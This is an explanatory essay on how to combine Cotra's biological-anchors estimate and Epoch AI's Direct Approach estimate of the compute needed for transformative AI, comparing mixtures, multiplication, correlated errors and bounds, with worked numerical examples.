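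The semi-informative estimate is also weak evidence on its own. It depends heavily on the first-year probability, which Davidson chose by judgement and partly by checking whether the resulting forecasts seemed reasonable. It also leaves out how close AI systems are to human abilities. According to Epoch AI, Davidson thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, since the systems of the time were far less capable than AGI. AI has improved a lot since 2021, but the method still counts each year without AGI only as another failure, which lowers the estimated probability for the next year.

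## Combining the two estimates

Cotra's report and the Direct Approach each give a probability distribution for the compute requirement. A forecaster who takes both seriously has to combine them, usually by averaging or multiplying. Averaging can leave the forecaster less certain than either method alone would, while multiplying makes the forecaster more certain. Which is right depends on how the two estimates relate to each other and whether their errors are independent.

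### A worked example

Suppose two methods estimate the requirement at 10^36 and 10^32 FLOP, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution on a logarithmic scale and a spread of three orders of magnitude. The first figure is close to Cotra's median, and the second is close to the Direct Approach's central estimate after Epoch AI adjusted it downward. The equal spreads are only for illustration.

A weighted mixture treats the estimates as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct. The forecaster decides how likely each is to be correct and averages the distributions using those weights. With equal weights, the mixture centers on 10^34. Each estimate is two orders of magnitude from that center, which adds to the variance:

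spread = √(3² + 2²) = 3.6

The mixture is wider than either estimate because the forecaster doesn't know which method to believe. It does not assume that the methods err independently. If they share an error, the mixture will contain it too, but combining the estimates will not have made the forecaster more confident.

Multiplication treats the estimates as separate measurements of the same quantity. The forecaster multiplies the two probabilities at each level of compute and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A requirement then gets a high probability only if both methods find it plausible. The result again centers on 10^34, but it is narrower than either estimate:

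spread = 3 / √2 = 2.1

This is correct only if the errors are independent. If their correlation is ρ, the combined spread is 3 × √((1 + ρ) / 2). For example, if errors common to both methods have a spread of 2, and each method's total spread is 3, the correlation is 0.44 and the combined spread is about 2.5.

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent estimates would be equally precise. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For J sources that are equally precise and equally correlated, the number is

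n = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

With two sources and a correlation of 0.44, n is 2 / 1.44, or about 1.4.

| Rule | Center | Spread | Middle 80% | Chance that 10^30 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | 10^34 | 3.6 | 10^29.3 to 10^38.7 | 14% |
| Multiplication, correlation of 0.44 | 10^34 | 2.5 | 10^30.7 to 10^37.3 | 6% |
| Multiplication, independent errors | 10^34 | 2.1 | 10^31.3 to 10^36.7 | 3% |

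The choice of rule has no effect on the center here, but it changes the probability of a low requirement almost fivefold.

A forecaster can treat the estimates as bounds instead of choosing a central value. The first method gives a 90% probability that the requirement is below 10^39.8 FLOP, and the second gives over 99%. Any weighted average of the two therefore gives at least 90%, so the forecaster can state this limit without deciding which method to trust. The limit is useful only if at least one of the methods is sound.

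### Mixtures and rival hypotheses

Cotra combines her six anchors in a weighted mixture, where each weight is her probability that the requirement is distributed roughly as that anchor predicts. She counts an anchor as correct if the training run uses an amount of computation well within its range, even if the training looks nothing like her description. The ranges overlap, so a run of 10^34 FLOP would fit both the genome and medium-horizon anchors. This makes the weights harder to interpret but has little effect on the forecast, because moving weight between two similar distributions barely changes their average.

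David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, thought the mixture discarded useful information. In his view, all the frameworks measure the same thing, so a Bayesian should multiply their distributions. If two distributions hardly overlap, their product can fall in the gap between them, where values are least unlikely given both. Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, not to multiply them mechanically, and he ended up preferring a single framework with two levels of training. The lower level is one training run, which corresponds to an animal growing up. The upper level is the search for a good design, which researchers carry out for AI and evolution carried out for brains.

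His argument does not work for the three neural network anchors, because the first transformative model cannot have both a short and a long horizon. If the distributions for the two horizons had equal spreads, multiplying them would give a center of about 10^34.5 FLOP, halfway on a log scale between their medians of 10^31 and 10^38. The result would be narrower than either distribution, even though evidence for one horizon is evidence against the other. A mixture of the two distributions would allow for either horizon.

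His argument is better suited to Cotra's report and the Direct Approach. Each gives an overall estimate of the same requirement, and evidence for one does not count against the other. A forecaster who mixes the two estimates ignores the possibility that both contain useful information. But the Direct Approach estimates an upper bound, so a forecaster must adjust it downward before treating it as a second measurement.

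A mixture also can't account for uncertainty about an assumption that all its components share. Cotra used a single set of growth rates with all six anchors, so no choice of weights could have allowed for much faster algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast.

### Epoch's average of models

In *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines*, Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla (2023) applied a mixture to whole forecasts. They asked eight Epoch staff members how likely each of five models was to have essentially accurate assumptions and methods, and averaged the answers.

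| Model | Average weight | Lowest and highest weight | Probability by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% |
| Phase transitions in economic growth | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% |
| Count of insights needed | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% |

The weighted average is 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089. (Multiplying the figures in the table gives 29% by 2050. The review averaged curves fitted to each forecast, which accounts for the difference.)

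The result depends heavily on whose weights one uses. The staff member who trusted Cotra's model most gave it a weight of 0.83, which implies a probability of about 41% by 2050. The one who trusted it least gave it 0.14, which implies about 16%. Epoch AI warns that the average is sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the method of combining them.

The stated justification for averaging the models is that each starts from different assumptions. The total probability is then the sum of each model's probability multiplied by the chance that its assumptions are true. This is valid only if exactly one set of assumptions is true, which is doubtful here. Giving Davidson's semi-informative priors a weight of 0.28 and Cotra's model a weight of 0.50 treats them as mutually exclusive, but a forecaster could start with Davidson's priors and revise them using Cotra's evidence.

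For the five forecasts based on judgement instead of an explicit model, Wynroe and his coauthors used a different method, the weighted geometric mean of the odds, reasoning that each forecaster had already considered all the evidence. That gave 57% by 2050. One of the five was Cotra's updated 2022 forecast, which she derived from the same model that has half the weight in the model-based group. The two averages therefore share an input, and the review does not estimate how much the forecasts depend on one another.

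The review came out before Epoch published the Direct Approach. Adding the Direct Approach to the average as a sixth model would give it weight regardless of which inputs it shares with Cotra's report.

### Multiplying dependent estimates

With realistic spreads, multiplying the distributions narrows the estimate less than it does in the worked example. The medians of Cotra's anchors have a spread of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and Epoch AI's adjustment reduces the spread of the Direct Approach from about 7 to 5. Multiplication weights each estimate by one over the square of its spread, so Cotra's gets about two thirds of the weight. With Cotra's estimate centered on 10^36 and the Direct Approach on 10^32, the result has a center of 10^34.7 and a spread of 2.9. Even if the errors are fully independent, the Direct Approach reduces the spread of Cotra's estimate by only 0.6 orders of magnitude.

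More estimates help little if they are all correlated. By Clemen and Winkler's formula, three estimates with a correlation of 0.44 are worth 1.6 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.44, or 2.3. A third estimate whose errors were independent of the first two would raise the total from 1.4 to 2.4. Models such as *GATE* that reuse Cotra's requirement have a correlation of 1 with it, so together with it they count as a single estimate.

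Human experts' estimates are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists earlier studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These studies correlated the experts' estimates across many cases, so the figures are high partly because good experts agree when they are right. The formula uses the correlation between the experts' errors, which is harder to measure.

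Broomell and Budescu also modeled where such correlations come from. In their model, each expert combines several pieces of information, or cues, with different weights and some random error. The correlation between cues is central, because two experts who rely on different cues will still tend to agree if those cues are correlated. The two compute estimates could be correlated in a similar way, because their scaling laws describe similar networks. Replacing one law with the other would therefore make the methods only slightly more dependent on each other.

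Research on climate sensitivity is a well-developed example of combining estimates by multiplication. Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. For years the usual range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and many observational studies could not rule out more than 6°C. In *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2006) argued that combining several independent lines of evidence with Bayes' theorem could greatly reduce this uncertainty. In *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Cooke and Wielicki (2018) warned that common rules of thumb for combining different kinds of evidence easily mislead people.

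In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), Sherwood, Webb and colleagues combined what scientists know about individual climate processes, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and evidence of ancient climates. Their 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6 to 3.9°C, narrower than in earlier assessments. They attribute the narrower range partly to the fact that the three lines of evidence agree and are largely independent.

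Sherwood and colleagues examined whether their lines of evidence were independent. They devoted a chapter to what the lines have in common, such as relying on the same global climate models, and ran a simple test of how dependence would affect the result. Under a set of plausible changes to their assumptions, the 66% range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C.

AI forecasters can copy this procedure but should not expect a similar gain. The ends of the climate range differ by a factor of 1.5, while a spread of three orders of magnitude is a factor of 1,000 in each direction. Climate scientists also have ice cores and thermometer readings, which come from different physical processes and which they can check against other observations, whereas the most uncertain inputs to the two compute estimates are largely judgements.

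### Estimates as bounds

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's report with a climate model, which, as he understands it, estimates every major factor that affects the temperature and combines them into a best guess. Cotra's report leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter. It treats computation as the only obstacle and transformative AI as the result of one huge training run, whereas he expects many specialized systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. He still finds the report useful for setting limits on reasonable forecasts.

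He bases his limits on how much computation the report expects developers to be able to afford. By 2060, they could afford some of the largest training runs that might conceivably be needed, with models ten times the size of a brain, and he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. On most topics, he would translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because such an unusual claim needs more support. By 2100, developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed, and his probability rises to two thirds. He could also sympathize with some other probabilities.

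| Date | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The Direct Approach's forecast is higher than all three ranges. Karnofsky wrote in 2021, before Epoch AI published that forecast, and he based his limits on Cotra's growth rates as well as her compute requirement. Faster algorithmic progress alone would make the same amounts of computation affordable much sooner and so raise all his limits. Even considerable uncertainty about the requirement changes his limits little, because a training run of evolutionary size would meet nearly every requirement Cotra considers plausible. The limits are much more sensitive to assumptions about when computation becomes affordable.

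A forecaster can combine a lower limit from one method with an upper limit from another even if the two methods' errors are related. If each limit has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 81% when they are independent and at least 80% however they are related. A shared error can raise that chance, because the limits then tend to fail together.

Independence matters if the forecaster wants one limit to hold when the other fails. If two upper limits each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 99% if they are independent, but only 90% if they always fail together. The higher limit holds if either one does. The lower limit is more informative, but only as reliable as the method used to derive it.

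A reliable upper bound can lower an estimate substantially. In the worked example, the first method puts the requirement at 10^36 FLOP, with a spread of 3 orders of magnitude. If a forecaster knew for certain that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, ruling out all higher values would lower the median from 10^36 to 10^33.3. The Direct Approach's unadjusted figure of 10^35 is too uncertain as an upper bound to justify ruling out everything above it.

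If the two estimates describe different workable training methods, one needing 10^36 FLOP and the other 10^32, developers would presumably use the one that needs less compute, so the requirement is the lower of the two figures. With the spreads in the worked example and independent errors, the lower figure averages about 10^31.6 FLOP, which is below both central estimates. A mixture or product of the estimates centers on 10^34, more than two orders of magnitude higher. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the estimates are for the same kind of training or for two different kinds. Cotra's neural network anchors and the Direct Approach both describe scaled-up versions of current networks, so they are closer to two estimates of one requirement.

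### What agreement can show

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement between imperfect models is evidence. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" are the simplifications that every model of a natural population makes. Levins argued that if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any of those simplifications.

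Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) objected that this clearly works only when one of the models is known to be true, because a result they all share must then be true as well. If they are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, it is not obvious why their agreement should count as evidence, since it may come from a shared assumption. Orzack and Sober also thought that Levins had not explained what makes models independent.

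The problem that Orzack and Sober describe applies to Cotra's report and the Direct Approach. Nobody knows whether either is close to the truth, and because both assume that current methods would work with enough computation, their agreement cannot support that assumption.

Jonah Schupbach (2018) argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a second method adds evidence if it can rule out a rival explanation of the first method's result. The two methods need not be fully independent. They can share many inputs, as long as they differ in the one that produced the result according to the rival explanation.

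The Direct Approach doesn't use an estimate of the brain's computation. If it gave a requirement similar to Cotra's, it would therefore be less likely that Cotra's estimate resulted from Carlsmith greatly overestimating that computation. A mistake about horizon length would also become less likely. Agreement between the two estimates would do little to rule out a failure of the scaling laws at large sizes, because that would affect both.

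Another rival explanation is that the Direct Approach's researchers already had Cotra's figure in mind when they chose the task length and slowdown by judgement. Barnett had read and criticized her report, so her estimate could have influenced what seemed reasonable to him. There is no evidence that this happened, but nothing in the method rules it out. The proposed experiment with human judges would help by replacing a guess about the slowdown with a measurement.

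The two estimates are also so wide that they can easily agree. With spreads of 3.5 and 7 orders of magnitude, independent errors would produce a typical gap of nearly eight. Cotra's median and the unadjusted Direct Approach differ by only one order of magnitude, but a gap of seven would also have been consistent with both methods being sound, so their agreement provides little support for either.

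### A procedure for combining them

A forecaster can get most of the benefit of multiplying the two estimates without guessing how correlated they are. The first step is to list the inputs and assumptions the two methods share. Once Cotra's data law uses the 2022 results, these include the exponents a and b, the use of human performance as a target, the reduced probability of low requirements, and the premise that current methods would work with enough computation.

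The forecaster next changes each shared number in both models at once. For example, lowering b from 0.28 to 0.23 raises Cotra's estimate from 10^36 to about 10^36.9 and the Direct Approach's from 10^35 to about 10^39.1. The forecaster repeats this for several values of b and multiplies the two resulting distributions each time. Multiplying them is reasonable because, with b fixed, most of the remaining error comes from inputs that the methods do not share. The forecaster then averages the results, giving more weight to the more plausible values of b, to account for the uncertainty about b.

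The spreads behind the correlation of 0.44 show that this gives the right answer. Each method has a shared spread of 2 (a variance of 4) and its own spread of about 2.2 (a variance of 5). Multiplication halves the methods' own variance to 2.5 but leaves the shared variance unchanged. The total variance is 6.5, which gives a spread of about 2.5, the same as in the table.

Changing an input in both estimates at once also shows which errors cancel out. Lowering a by 0.05 raises the Direct Approach's estimate by more than it lowers Cotra's. But Cotra's estimate has a spread of 3.5, compared with 7 for the Direct Approach, so it gets four times the weight and the combined estimate hardly changes. The same reduction in b raises the combined estimate by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Measuring b more precisely would therefore improve the combined forecast more than measuring a with the same precision.

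The human target takes more judgement because it has different units in the two models. Someone who thinks a model could transform the economy while falling well short of human abilities might reduce Cotra's F tenfold and halve the Direct Approach's task length. Each change lowers the requirement by about two orders of magnitude. Applying only one would make the methods disagree for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

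Cotra and Epoch AI both lower the probability of low compute requirements, and the combined estimate should include that adjustment only once. If each halves the probability of some requirement, multiplying their published distributions cuts it to a quarter, even though both adjustments rest on largely the same evidence. The forecaster should remove both adjustments, combine the distributions, and then apply a single adjustment based on the latest training runs.

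The premise that current methods would work with enough computation has no numerical value to vary, and neither estimation method tests it, so its probability has to stay outside the multiplication. Suppose each estimate gives a 10% chance that no amount of computation would be enough, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the two sets of odds gives 1 to 81, or about 1.2%, as though two separate investigations had each found the premise likely. A forecaster who starts out giving a 10% chance that the premise is false should still give it 10% after combining the estimates, and the combined distribution applies only to the other 90%.
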